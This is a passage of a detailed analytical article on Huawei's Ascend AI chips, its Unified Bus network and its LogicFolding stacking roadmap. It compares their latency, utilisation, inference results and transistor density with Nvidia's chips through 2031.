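In an ordinary AI cluster, data passes through several networks that use different protocols. PCIe links a chip to its host processor, NVLink or something similar links it to chips in the same server or rack, and Ethernet or InfiniBand links it to the rest. Each time data crosses from one network to another, the system has to convert it, buffer it and exchange confirmations, which takes time. Unified Bus avoids these steps by using one protocol, so a chip can use another chip's memory much as it uses its own, and the hardware keeps copies of the same data consistent.

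He Tingbo writes that this cuts the time needed to reach remote memory from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds, or roughly 500-fold. She is comparing it with networks that use TCP/IP-type software, which is designed for general internet traffic. AI clusters avoid such networks for their heaviest traffic and use RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory without involving the other's operating system and typically takes a few microseconds. The gain over RDMA would be a few dozen-fold. Nvidia's NVLink also gives a chip direct access to another chip's memory, but He Tingbo gives no latency for it, so her comparison doesn't show that Huawei's network responds faster than Nvidia's.

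The 100-nanosecond figure also can't apply across a whole SuperPoD. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of glass fibre, so it takes about 500 nanoseconds to travel 100 metres, the reach Huawei gives for its optical links, even without any switches. Huawei gave a latency of 2.1 microseconds for Unified Bus when it presented its Ascend plans in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The lower figure may be for neighbouring chips and the higher one for distant chips, but Huawei doesn't give distances for either.

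In real use the advantage is smaller still. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, which contain hundreds of sub-networks (experts) and send each token to only a few of them. When the experts are on different chips, the system has to dispatch each token to the right chips and then combine the results. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports times for both steps with the experts spread over 256 processors. Dispatching took 152 microseconds on Huawei's system and 194 on Nvidia H800s using RDMA, so Unified Bus was 1.3 times as fast. Combining took 149 microseconds on Huawei's system and 360 on the H800s, so Unified Bus was 2.4 times as fast. The paper does not compare Unified Bus with NVLink, and most of its authors work for Huawei.

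Zuo and colleagues, who include Liao Heng, also write that modern AI workloads depend mainly on bandwidth and are not very sensitive to latency. This fits poorly with the Tau Scaling Law, which measures progress by delay. He Tingbo counts bandwidth as another result of τ, but lower latency does little to speed up a large transfer if the link can't carry more data per second.

CloudMatrix 384 doesn't yet run everything on one protocol. It uses Unified Bus among its own chips, RDMA to connect to other CloudMatrix systems, and ordinary Ethernet for storage and management.

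Huawei uses its optical module, Hi-ONE, to increase bandwidth. According to He Tingbo, copper cables are reliable at 400 gigabits a second per chip, but at several terabits they work only over short distances and too many are needed to fit in the cabinet. One Hi-ONE module carries 8 terabits (1 terabyte) a second over up to 100 metres, compared with less than one metre for copper. An Ascend 950 can send data at about the same rate, so each chip would need only one module.

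### Large networks and what their bandwidth figures mean

Huawei's scale-up domains, the groups of chips on a system's fastest network, are much larger than Nvidia's. The bandwidths below are one-way figures from Epoch AI.

| System | Chips in the domain | Bandwidth per chip | Full speed between any two chips, with all sending at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | yes |
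| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | no |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | yes |

A network is non-blocking if every chip can send at full speed at once without congesting the shared links. CloudMatrix 384 achieves this with two layers of switches. Each of its 48 servers holds eight Ascend chips and seven switch chips. Another 112 switch chips connect the servers, each with 48 ports, one for every server. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as its chips can send, so a transfer to another server loses less than 3% of its bandwidth.

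The system uses 448 switch chips across its two layers to connect 384 AI chips. Every port in the upper layer is already in use, so a larger non-blocking system would need bigger switches or a third layer.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD has a hierarchical network instead. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight of these groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips have the best connections, while data for a distant chip passes through links that many other chips share. Each chip can send data into the network at the 1 terabyte a second shown in the table, but the data may not reach the other end of the SuperPoD at that rate.

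Suppose, for example, that the links leaving each 1,024-chip group can carry a quarter of what its chips can send. If every chip sent data evenly to all the others, seven-eighths of it would leave the group. Each chip could then send only about 0.29 terabytes a second (0.25 ÷ 0.875). Software that kept most of the traffic inside each group would avoid this loss. The real ratio is unknown because Huawei hasn't published the SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other half.

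On Nvidia's network, bandwidth falls to 0.1 terabytes a second per chip once data leaves the 72-chip rack, a ninth of what Blackwell chips have inside the rack. A job that needs thousands of chips could therefore run into a slow link sooner on Nvidia's system than on Huawei's.

But Huawei needs a domain several times larger than Nvidia's just to put the same computing power on one fast network. A rack of 72 B300s has the same peak 4-bit performance as 486 Ascend 950s, which would fill almost eight of Huawei's racks. A lot of traffic that stays inside one Nvidia rack would therefore have to travel between racks in a SuperPoD. The full SuperPoD is much larger than that, with the peak performance of about 17 Nvidia racks.

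Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from a large domain. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of its main layers, and Zuo and colleagues spread them over 160 Ascend chips, with one expert on each of the 320 dies, so that each die stores and runs less of the model. This arrangement wouldn't fit in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, although Nvidia's faster chips also need it less.

Epoch AI adds that the network's lower bandwidth between distant chips may matter less here because, according to Huawei, 96% of the messages in such a system are only two bytes long. But token data may still make up most of the traffic. Zuo and colleagues needed 7.5 kilobytes to send one token to an expert, so the two-byte messages may be mostly signals and counters.

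### How much waiting there is to remove

Faster connections can only remove the time that chips spend waiting for data. If they wait for a fraction f of the time, the most that Huawei could gain by removing all of it is:

**maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)**

Faster connections could at most double the work done by chips that spend half their time waiting. To match a chip 6.75 times as fast, Huawei's chips would have to spend about 85% of their time waiting (f = 1 − 1/6.75), even if the faster chip gained nothing from better connections. Matching a chip four times as fast would still require 75%.

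Chips seem to spend much less time waiting in actual training runs. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a test in which engineers trained a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 384 Ascend 910C chips. The chips spent 65.1% of each step calculating, 31.4% waiting for communication and 3.5% idle for other reasons. If perfect connections had removed all the waiting and idle time, the run would have been 1.54 times as fast (1/0.651). Most of the communication delay came from sending tokens to experts.

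The chips in this test reached only 19.1% of their peak performance. They were calculating 65.1% of the time, so they must have averaged about 29% of peak while calculating (0.191/0.651). Slow memory, inefficient software and repeated calculations can cause such losses, and a faster network would fix none of them. Tau scaling in its broadest sense also covers delays inside the chip, so Huawei might recover some of this lost performance. But even at 100% of peak, the run would be only 5.2 times as fast.

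Slow chips also gain less from a fast network than fast chips do. In the earlier example, a training step takes 70 milliseconds of calculation and 30 of waiting. On the same network, a chip 6.75 times as fast would calculate for about 10 milliseconds and still wait for 30. The step would take 40 milliseconds instead of 100, so the faster chip would finish it only 2.5 times as fast. This is the sound part of Huawei's argument, because poor connections do waste much of a fast chip's performance.

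If Huawei then removed all of the waiting, its step would take 70 milliseconds, still longer than its rival's 40. If the rival also removed its waiting, its step would take 10 milliseconds, and the full 6.75-fold gap would return. Better connections therefore help Huawei catch up only while its network is clearly better than Nvidia's.

### Training on Ascend

Communication is a particular problem in training mixtures of experts. In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters, so calculation grows with the model and communication takes a smaller share of each step. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that calculation no longer keeps pace with the model's size when each token uses only a few experts. The chips still have to store the whole model and send tokens around it, but they do much less arithmetic per token.

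Software can let chips do most of this communication while they calculate. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) reports training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team split the work into small pieces so that chips could calculate with one piece while exchanging data for another, which overlapped 95% of the main communication with calculation. Utilisation reached 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips.

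Most of that improvement came from elsewhere. Better use of memory raised utilisation by 16%, and hiding communication then added 11%. Reducing host-processor delays added another 16%, and merging small operations added 6%. The chips were also idle about 10% of the time because the model was split into stages and some had to wait for others. More bandwidth wouldn't remove that delay. The team's simulations of different model designs also suggested that training is usually limited by calculation and inference by access to memory.

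The team later refined these methods for a smaller model. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative increase in utilisation, partly because engineers spread the experts over fewer chips and so had less data to send. A very large domain, by contrast, is meant to let engineers spread the experts over more chips.

Utilisation of 19% or 30% isn't unusually low for this kind of model. *Piper* (2026) reports 20% to 50% for mixtures of experts on other hardware, and 20% for a trillion-parameter model on Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD chips. The models and methods differ too much to rank the systems, but these results give no sign that Huawei's networks raise training utilisation far above what others achieve, which they would have to do to make up for the weaker chips.

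High utilisation over a few minutes also doesn't guarantee that a training run will finish. The 505-billion-parameter test measured 21 steps, which took less than three minutes, whereas a frontier run lasts for weeks or months. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend but never completed a run. Huawei did finish training Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend, and reported that it performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1. So Ascend chips can train a large model, but the clearest success comes from the company that makes the chips and their software.

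Others have since post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models on CloudMatrix 384, adjusting all of the parameters (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). Post-training starts from a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and it usually needs much less computing power than that first stage. The main difficulties were memory, spreading the model's experts over many chips, sending tokens between them, overlapping that communication with computation, and writing efficient low-level routines. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei has its own Pangu models but still lacks a frontier lab that could prove what its chips can do.

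### Inference on Ascend

The evidence for Huawei's approach is better for inference. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix 384 and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia chips. The table lists results for reading the prompt and writing the answer separately. A teraflop here is a trillion operations a second of peak performance.

| System | Prompt tokens/s per chip | Per teraflop | Answer tokens/s per chip | Per teraflop |
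|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

Each Nvidia chip processed more tokens, but Huawei's usually processed more relative to its peak performance. By this measure, Huawei's chip was 10% ahead of DeepSeek's test and 17% ahead of SGLang's when writing answers. When reading prompts, it was 18% ahead of SGLang's but 5% behind DeepSeek's. Zuo and colleagues think DeepSeek's prompt figure reflects a nearly perfect distribution of work among the model's experts. They estimate that CloudMatrix 384 would reach 4.45 tokens per teraflop under the same conditions, 12% more than DeepSeek's figure.

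These leads can't all be due to the network. The speed of generating an answer depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing power, and the 910C has about as much memory bandwidth as an H100 but less computing power. Measuring performance per unit of peak computing power therefore makes the 910C look more efficient. The Nvidia chips were also in clusters of ordinary servers, where traffic between servers uses slower links. Nvidia racks that connect 72 chips with NVLink would remove part of Huawei's advantage.

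Another of their tests shows more directly what Unified Bus contributes. Overlapping communication with calculation made the system write answers only 6% to 9% faster, while the developers of SGLang had reported a 35% gain from the same technique on H100s. Huawei's chips had less to gain because they already spent less time waiting for communication, which also means that an even faster network would do little to speed up the writing of answers. Overlapping helped more with processing prompts, raising throughput by 23% to 31%.

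Huawei's network also helps its chips reuse earlier calculations. In a long conversation, the model has already processed most of the prompt, so the system can store the intermediate results and fetch them instead of calculating them again. CloudMatrix 384 keeps them in a pool of memory that all its chips can reach. Fetching them over Unified Bus instead of the Ethernet network let the system process prompts up to 52% faster.

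Inference has gone much better for DeepSeek than its attempt at training. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling heavy customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the average request was about 98,000 tokens long. The median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens a second.

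These speeds depend heavily on reusing stored results. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek releases its Ascend inference code") reports that the system could reuse 97.2% of input tokens, which leaves about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. A fully loaded chip can read about 26,000 new tokens a second, so it would read these in about a tenth of a second. Reading the whole prompt from scratch would take almost four seconds of one chip's time.

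DeepSeek measured these speeds on a system called UBL128. The name suggests a domain of 128 chips, so the results are probably weak evidence of how well a SuperPoD with 8,192 chips would work. They also don't include utilisation or a comparison with Nvidia. But the released code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so outsiders should be able to run the same model on both kinds of chip.

Better inference on Ascend could also help Chinese labs with training, even if Ascend itself never becomes good at it, because labs could train on the Nvidia chips they no longer need for inference. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) (roughly, "Ascend and DeepSeek put Chinese chips on an equal footing in inference") summarises research by stockbrokers who expect labs to serve customers on Ascend and keep their Nvidia chips for developing models. The brokers also expect inference on Chinese chips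 to become a business much sooner than training, though they have an interest in promoting the companies that would benefit.

### Huawei's software

Huawei's CANN software translates models written in common tools such as PyTorch into instructions for Ascend chips. It includes drivers, a library of optimised routines, and a compiler that combines and schedules operations. CUDA does the same job for Nvidia's chips, and most AI researchers already write code for it.

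Zuo and colleagues claim that moving existing work to CANN is almost effortless, which is hard to believe after DeepSeek's trouble with R2. Their measurements do show that experts can make individual operations run efficiently. Ascend reached 77% to 83% of its peak in 8-bit matrix multiplication, the most common calculation in AI models. In DeepSeek's type of attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, it reached 65%, compared with 67% on an H800. The low utilisation in training must therefore come largely from the other operations and from coordinating them all.

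Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". Both can be right for different users. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its own libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts, and Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at low-level programming. A lab without such engineers can now use their code, but may still struggle with a new type of model that the code doesn't cover.

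Huawei has also made the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a whole block of data, which suits simple hardware but not software written for Nvidia chips. The Ascend 950 also supports the style used by Nvidia's CUDA, in which programmers write instructions for many small threads. Huawei used some of the die's scarce area for this support.

Software can matter as much as the network or the chip. Epoch AI cites tests on one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks in which changing only the inference software raised output per chip almost fivefold, from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second, at the same speed for each user. Improving CANN may therefore raise Ascend's real performance more than Unified Bus can, but Nvidia's customers will also keep improving their software.

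### The cost of using more chips

Huawei can still match the total performance of an Nvidia system by connecting more chips. This helps a lab that has to finish one large job, but the added chips are then unavailable for other work. Running them also uses a lot of electricity, a problem He Tingbo recognised when she wrote that her law doesn't limit energy.

Shan and Patel published a reading of 203 W from an Ascend 950PR with no program running. At that power, the 486 Ascends needed to match a rack of 72 B300s would use almost 100 kW while idle, whereas the Nvidia rack uses roughly 130 kW under load. This single reading may not be typical, and the SuperPoD uses the 950DT, which has the same logic dies but different memory. Optical links and switches would add to the total. But export controls don't restrict electricity, so China can probably accept high power use more easily than it can obtain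 better chips.

A system with more chips also fails more often. If Huawei used 6.75 times as many chips as Nvidia for the same training run, and the chips were equally reliable, chip failures would interrupt the run 6.75 times as often. The software would have to detect each fault, replace the chip and restart from a saved copy without losing much work. Tom's Hardware notes that developers working with Nvidia can often fit a large job into a few racks, while Huawei's customers have to divide the same job among many more chips and keep them synchronized.

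## The timetable to 2031 and what Nvidia will sell by then

Even with faster networks, most of the gap between Ascend and Nvidia's chips remains, so Huawei also has to improve the chips. It plans three more generations of Ascend before the Ascend 990, the first with LogicFolding, arrives around 2030. The 2031 date that appears more often in press coverage is for a transistor-density target in Huawei's plans for Kirin phone chips. He Tingbo's May paper gives no density for any Ascend. Nvidia will probably be selling stacked logic by 2028, on a process about twice as dense as SMIC's.

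### The Ascend chips before 2030

In April, Huawei (2026) still planned to launch the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the last quarter of 2028. At the company's annual conference on 17 September, rotating chairman David Wang said that it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026). The DT is for training and generating answers, and the PR is for processing prompts and for recommendation systems. The new date for the 960DT is nine months earlier than planned in April, as Cooter (2026) noted in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*.

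The specifications below for the 960 and later chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026; roughly, "Huawei's Ascend 960DT AI accelerators with 288 GB of memory"). One PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations a second.

| Chip | Launch | 8-bit peak (PFLOPS) | 4-bit peak (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | LogicFolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | no |
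| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 | no |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 | no |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | no |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 | no |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 | no |
| Ascend 990 | around 2030 | no figure | no figure | no figure | yes |

Neither AsiaOne nor ServerNews reported a new date for the 990 or an earlier use of folding, so the date in He Tingbo's paper still stands.

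The new plan looks much faster than the old one at 4-bit precision. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) notes that the 960PR has twice the expected 4-bit performance. The 970's 4-bit speed has also risen, from the 8 PFLOPS listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* to 14, but its 8-bit speed has fallen from 4 PFLOPS to 3.6. More silicon or a better process would have raised both numbers, so most of the 4-bit gain must come from redesigned arithmetic units. This helps inference, where 4-bit numbers are most common, much more than training, which mostly uses 8 or 16 bits.

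Even at 8 bits, the plan calls for a 7.2-fold increase in three years without folding. SMIC's process can supply only a small part of that. Epoch AI thinks the 970 will probably move from N+3 to a new process, N+4, which would raise density by about 20%. The remaining factor of six would have to come from larger dies, more dies per package, faster clocks and better arithmetic units. If it all came from extra silicon, the 980 would need about 12 dies the size of the two in the 950. Epoch AI therefore calls Huawei's near-term plan largely a packaging roadmap. Large packages are risky because one bad die or failed connection can waste everything else in the package.

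Some of these chips may be stacked even though they aren't folded. He Tingbo's paper includes coarser kinds of stacking before the 990, and a 970 or 980 with its arithmetic on one die and its cache on another would fit her description. Epoch AI writes that no Ascend before the 990 will use 3D stacking, but He's paper is the better authority on Huawei's plans.

The 980's memory bandwidth may be the least certain number in the table. It is 2.7 times the 970's and well above the 22 TB/s of Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI says Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best, and that even the 970's 14.4 TB/s would require memory between HBM3E and HBM4, the two newest generations.

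### Two ways to measure density

Huawei calculates transistor density from the size of a standard cell, the small block that designers repeat to build logic:

**density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)**

The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next along a row, and the cell height is the height of the row. Each gate position has room for one pair of transistors, which is where the 2 comes from.

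STEEL Team and colleagues measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm when they took apart the flat Kirin 9030. That gives 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million transistors per square millimetre, almost exactly the 155 million that Huawei reports for its 2025 chip. The starting point of Huawei's density plan is therefore sound, at least by Huawei's own formula.

But the formula assumes that every gate position holds a working pair of transistors, and real circuits need gaps. A simple NAND gate has four transistors in two gate positions, plus a third position that isolates it from its neighbour. Its density on this process is 4 / (3 × 57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 103 million transistors per square millimetre, a third less than the formula gives.

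Chip analysts often use the Bohr metric instead, which weights the density of a NAND gate at 60% and that of a flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit, at 40%. By this measure, the same process has 113 million transistors per square millimetre.

Neither figure is a count of the transistors on a finished chip. He Tingbo gives an "area utilization" of 68% for Kirin, which probably means that cells fill about two-thirds of the available area. The formula doesn't account for the unfilled area, so the real density would be closer to 105 million, even before allowing for the gaps inside cells.

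Multiplying Huawei's targets by the ratio between the two measures, 113.4/153.9 ≈ 0.737, converts them into the analysts' unit. The table gives densities in millions of transistors per square millimetre. For folded chips, the densities in both columns are totals for all the layers over one footprint.

| Year | Huawei's formula | Bohr metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, flat | 155 | 113 |
| 2026, first folded Kirin | 238 | 175 |
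| 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 |

STEEL Team and colleagues give 215 for 2030 and 295 for 2031, which match the converted figures. Their 295 is Huawei's own target of 400 in another unit, not a sceptical estimate of what Huawei will achieve.

### What "1.4 nm-equivalent" means

Like other node names, "1.4 nm" is only a label. The smallest spacing between wires on SMIC's N+3 is 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm on Intel's current 18A ("1.8 nm") chips. But Intel's process is much denser. STEEL Team and colleagues found that N+3 is only slightly denser than TSMC's older N6 process.

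Huawei's phrase means that a folded chip would have as many transistors per square millimetre of footprint as a flat chip made on a 1.4 nm process. The phrase seems fair if the density to compare is 295 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI's figure for a stacked Nvidia chip implies about 250 million per square millimetre in each layer for TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, A16, so a little under 300 million would be reasonable for its 1.4 nm-class successor, A14.

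According to Epoch AI, TSMC aims to have A14 in production by 2029, two years before Huawei's target date. TSMC's customers could also stack A14 dies.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons with TSMC. Epoch AI writes that folding could let Huawei keep pace through 2030 with the density of TSMC's best flat chips. Huawei's figure of 292 for 2030 is higher than the roughly 250 for TSMC's A16, but the two numbers are in different units. In the Bohr metric, Huawei's figure is 215, slightly below the 224 of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin in 2026. By this measure, folding would bring Huawei's 2030 phone chip roughly level with a flat chip from four years earlier.

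### How Huawei could get from 292 to 400

Huawei expects density to rise by 54% with the first fold, by about 5% a year until 2030, and then by 37% in a single year. It expects the clock speed of Kirin's performance core to rise more steadily.

| Year | Density (Huawei's formula) | Top clock speed | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 2.75 GHz | in production |
| 2026 | 238 | 3.1 GHz | working silicon |
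| 2027 | – | 3.39 GHz | working silicon |
| 2028 | – | 3.71 GHz | design stage |
| 2029 | – | 4 GHz | design stage |
| 2030 | 292 | – | target |
| 2031 | 400 | about 5 GHz | target |

Two complete layers on N+3 can hold at most 2 × 155 = 310 million transistors per square millimetre. The first folded Kirin reaches 77% of that. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will spend the years to 2030 moving more of the circuit onto two layers, which would bring it to 94%, or 292 million. The limit falls to about 281 million if SMIC makes one of the layers on the older N+2, which has a density of about 126 million by Huawei's formula. Testers believe SMIC does this for the current chip. In that case, Huawei would have to move the lower layer to a better process to reach 292 million.

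A new process could explain the slow rise equally well. STEEL Team and colleagues worked out what SMIC's next two processes might look like without EUV. Their N+4 has a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, and their N+5 has 53 nm and 170 nm. Two full layers on N+4 could hold 374 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's 2030 target of 292 million is 78% of that limit, about the same share as today, so Huawei could meet it by moving both layers to N+4 and folding no more of the design than it does now.

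Neither explanation accounts for the jump to 400. The next table uses the same dimensions to show which combinations could reach it.

| Layers | Most they could hold | Share needed for 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Two on N+3 | 310 | impossible |
| Two on N+4 | 374 | impossible |
| Two on N+5 | 444 | 90% |
| Three on N+3 | 465 | 86% |
| Three on N+4 | 561 | 71% |

So Huawei needs either a third layer of logic or a process two generations beyond SMIC's best. STEEL Team and colleagues list the same two possibilities and add that SMIC might be using EUV for some steps by then. Huawei expects to have three or more layers eventually but hasn't said when.

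Both routes are difficult. A third layer needs another round of bonding and more vertical wires, and heat from the middle layer has to pass through one of the others. N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more of the wiring layers, and STEEL Team and colleagues expect it to take longer than the step from N+2 to N+3. N+2 and N+3 first appeared in Huawei phones two years apart, in 2023 and 2025, so N+4 in 2028 would be consistent with that. N+5 would also move power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, which SMIC has never done in production. Epoch AI expects SMIC to introduce N+4 and N+5 over the next five years. N+5 could therefore arrive around 2031, but with little time to spare.

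The 2031 date is not firm. The conclusion of He Tingbo's paper gives 2031 for a density above 400 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), but an earlier passage says only that density will rise "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" between 2026 and 2035. Huawei should be held to 2031 because it used that date in its public statement in May, though the looser wording would allow it to be four years late.

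None of this would automatically carry over to Ascend. Huawei's first folded Kirin came five years before the 400 target, and the Ascend 990 will be the first folded Ascend chip.

### What AMD and Nvidia will have by then

Stacking raises the density of TSMC's chips too. AMD's MI450X, a 2026 accelerator, has a top die on TSMC's N2 process and a base die on N3P. STEEL Team and colleagues count both layers over one footprint, as Huawei does, and get 460 million transistors per square millimetre. This figure uses the Bohr metric, so it is comparable with Huawei's 295 million, not its 400 million. It is already 56% higher than the density Huawei hopes to reach in 2031. Both figures are theoretical maximums.

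Nvidia's plans matter more because it sells far more AI chips. Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, began its rollout in the second half of 2026. Rubin Ultra should follow, and then Feynman in 2028. Feynman will reportedly have at least two layers of logic made on A16. Epoch AI puts Feynman's density at more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for an unfolded Ascend on N+4. If the upper layer used A16 and the lower one N3P, as Epoch AI considers possible, the total would still be about 470 million.

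A folded Ascend would close part of this gap. If the 990 uses N+4 and folding raises its density by 54%, as it did for the first Kirin, it would have about 212 million transistors per square millimetre, and Feynman's advantage would shrink from 3.6-fold to 2.4-fold. With two full layers of N+4, the advantage would be 1.8-fold, which is close to the difference between single layers of the two processes. Folding can therefore cancel Nvidia's gain from stacking, but not TSMC's advantage from better lithography. By 2030, Nvidia could also be selling Feynman's successor.

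Nvidia's packages will also grow. TSMC plans packages with an area 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. To catch up through package size, Huawei will have to enlarge its own packages faster than that.

Huawei's lead in network size may also shrink. Nvidia plans to connect up to 576 Rubin Ultra chips on its fastest network, and Feynman could raise this to 1,152 across eight racks. Huawei previously planned to connect 15,488 chips in an Atlas 960 SuperPoD. ServerNews reports that optical links can join up to 4,096 of the new 960DTs, but it is unclear whether this smaller system replaces the SuperPoD planned earlier. At 4-bit precision, 4,096 960DTs would have a peak of about 16,000 PFLOPS, compared with about 22,000 for 576 Rubin Ultras at Epoch AI's estimate of 38 PFLOPS each. 4,096 Ascend 970s would reach about 57,000.

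### The gap per chip

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in peak 4-bit performance per chip to grow from 6.75-fold today to about 17.5-fold in 2027, which implies about 35 PFLOPS for Rubin. This forecast is based on Huawei's earlier plan, in which the 950 remained Huawei's best chip for most of 2027. The new dates and specifications give much smaller ratios.

| Period | Huawei's chip (4-bit PFLOPS) | Nvidia's chip (4-bit PFLOPS) | Ratio |
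|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950: 2 | B300: 13.5 | 6.75 |
| Early 2027 | Ascend 960DT: 4 | Rubin: about 35 | about 9 |
| Late 2027 | Ascend 960PR: 8 | Rubin: about 35 | about 4.4 |
| 2028 | Ascend 970: 14 | Rubin Ultra: about 38 | about 2.7 |

The last row probably understates Nvidia's lead. It uses Epoch AI's central estimate of 38 PFLOPS for Rubin Ultra, which could be up to twice as fast as Rubin. If it is twice as fast, the ratio would be 5. Feynman, which has no performance figure yet, may also arrive in 2028. The 960PR's row applies only to work that needs little memory traffic, such as reading prompts, because the chip has about a ninth of Rubin's memory bandwidth.

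The ratios also depend on Huawei's new emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic. For training, the 8-bit figures are the better guide. At 8 bits, the Ascend 960DT will peak at 2 PFLOPS in early 2027, which only equals Nvidia's H100 from 2022, although the 960DT will have far more memory. Huawei's 8-bit figures have barely changed since 2025, except that the first 2 PFLOPS chip will arrive nine months sooner.

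Epoch AI also estimates the gap as a delay of three to four years, which holds up better than the 17.5 figure. It originally expected the 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived. Under Huawei's new plan, the 960PR should come close at 4 bits in the third quarter of 2027, a little under three years after the B200, but with less memory bandwidth. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, would have four-fifths of the 4-bit speed that Nvidia's Rubin has in 2026. The new roadmap brings the delay closer to three years for 4-bit inference, but at 8 bits it remains about four years or more.

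The gap looks smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip would provide 3.4 times as much 4-bit performance per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more when a model is generating its answer. But the 950DT has no authoritative price, and buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips can't choose between the two.

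### What could move the date of the first folded Ascend

Huawei's decision to bring forward the 960DT is weak evidence that the 990 will also come early. The 960DT has the computing speed, memory and bandwidth that Huawei announced for the 960 in 2025, so Huawei is releasing a chip it had already specified. But the 990 depends on a manufacturing method that Huawei has not yet used on a large chip. He Tingbo's September estimate for wider use of folding implies a date between 2029 and 2031.

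The next few Kirins should show whether 2029 is realistic. Huawei already had working silicon for the 2027 chip in May 2026. If that chip goes on sale in autumn 2027 at 3.39 GHz, with more of its logic spread across both layers, and is used in cheaper phones, not just the most expensive ones, Huawei will have shown that it can repeat the process and produce in volume. The schedule is tight, though, because a large chip typically takes two to three years to get from early design to mass production. To ship the 990 in 2030, Huawei would have to commit to a folded design in 2027 or 2028, after selling only one or two generations of folded phone chips.

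Huawei could also bring the date forward by starting with a less ambitious design that puts cache under the arithmetic units, as AMD's accelerators do. It might call such a chip folded, since the current Kirin has a similar layout. Anyone judging whether Huawei has met its date should therefore check what is on each layer.

The most likely causes of delay are poor yields on large stacked dies, heat, and slow progress on design software. Memory could also cause a delay, since Huawei would have little reason to hurry if it couldn't give the 990 more bandwidth than the 980. Huawei could also meet a launch date without producing chips in volume. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

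Nvidia's dates can slip too. Epoch AI cites reports that the densest Rubin Ultra racks have moved to 2028 and that Nvidia may cut the chip's memory from the planned terabyte to as little as 192 GB because of the shortage. If Feynman slipped by a year and the 990 came a year early, both companies would start selling stacked logic in 2029, but Nvidia would still have nearly twice as many transistors on each layer.

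## What LogicFolding would add to China's total AI computing supply

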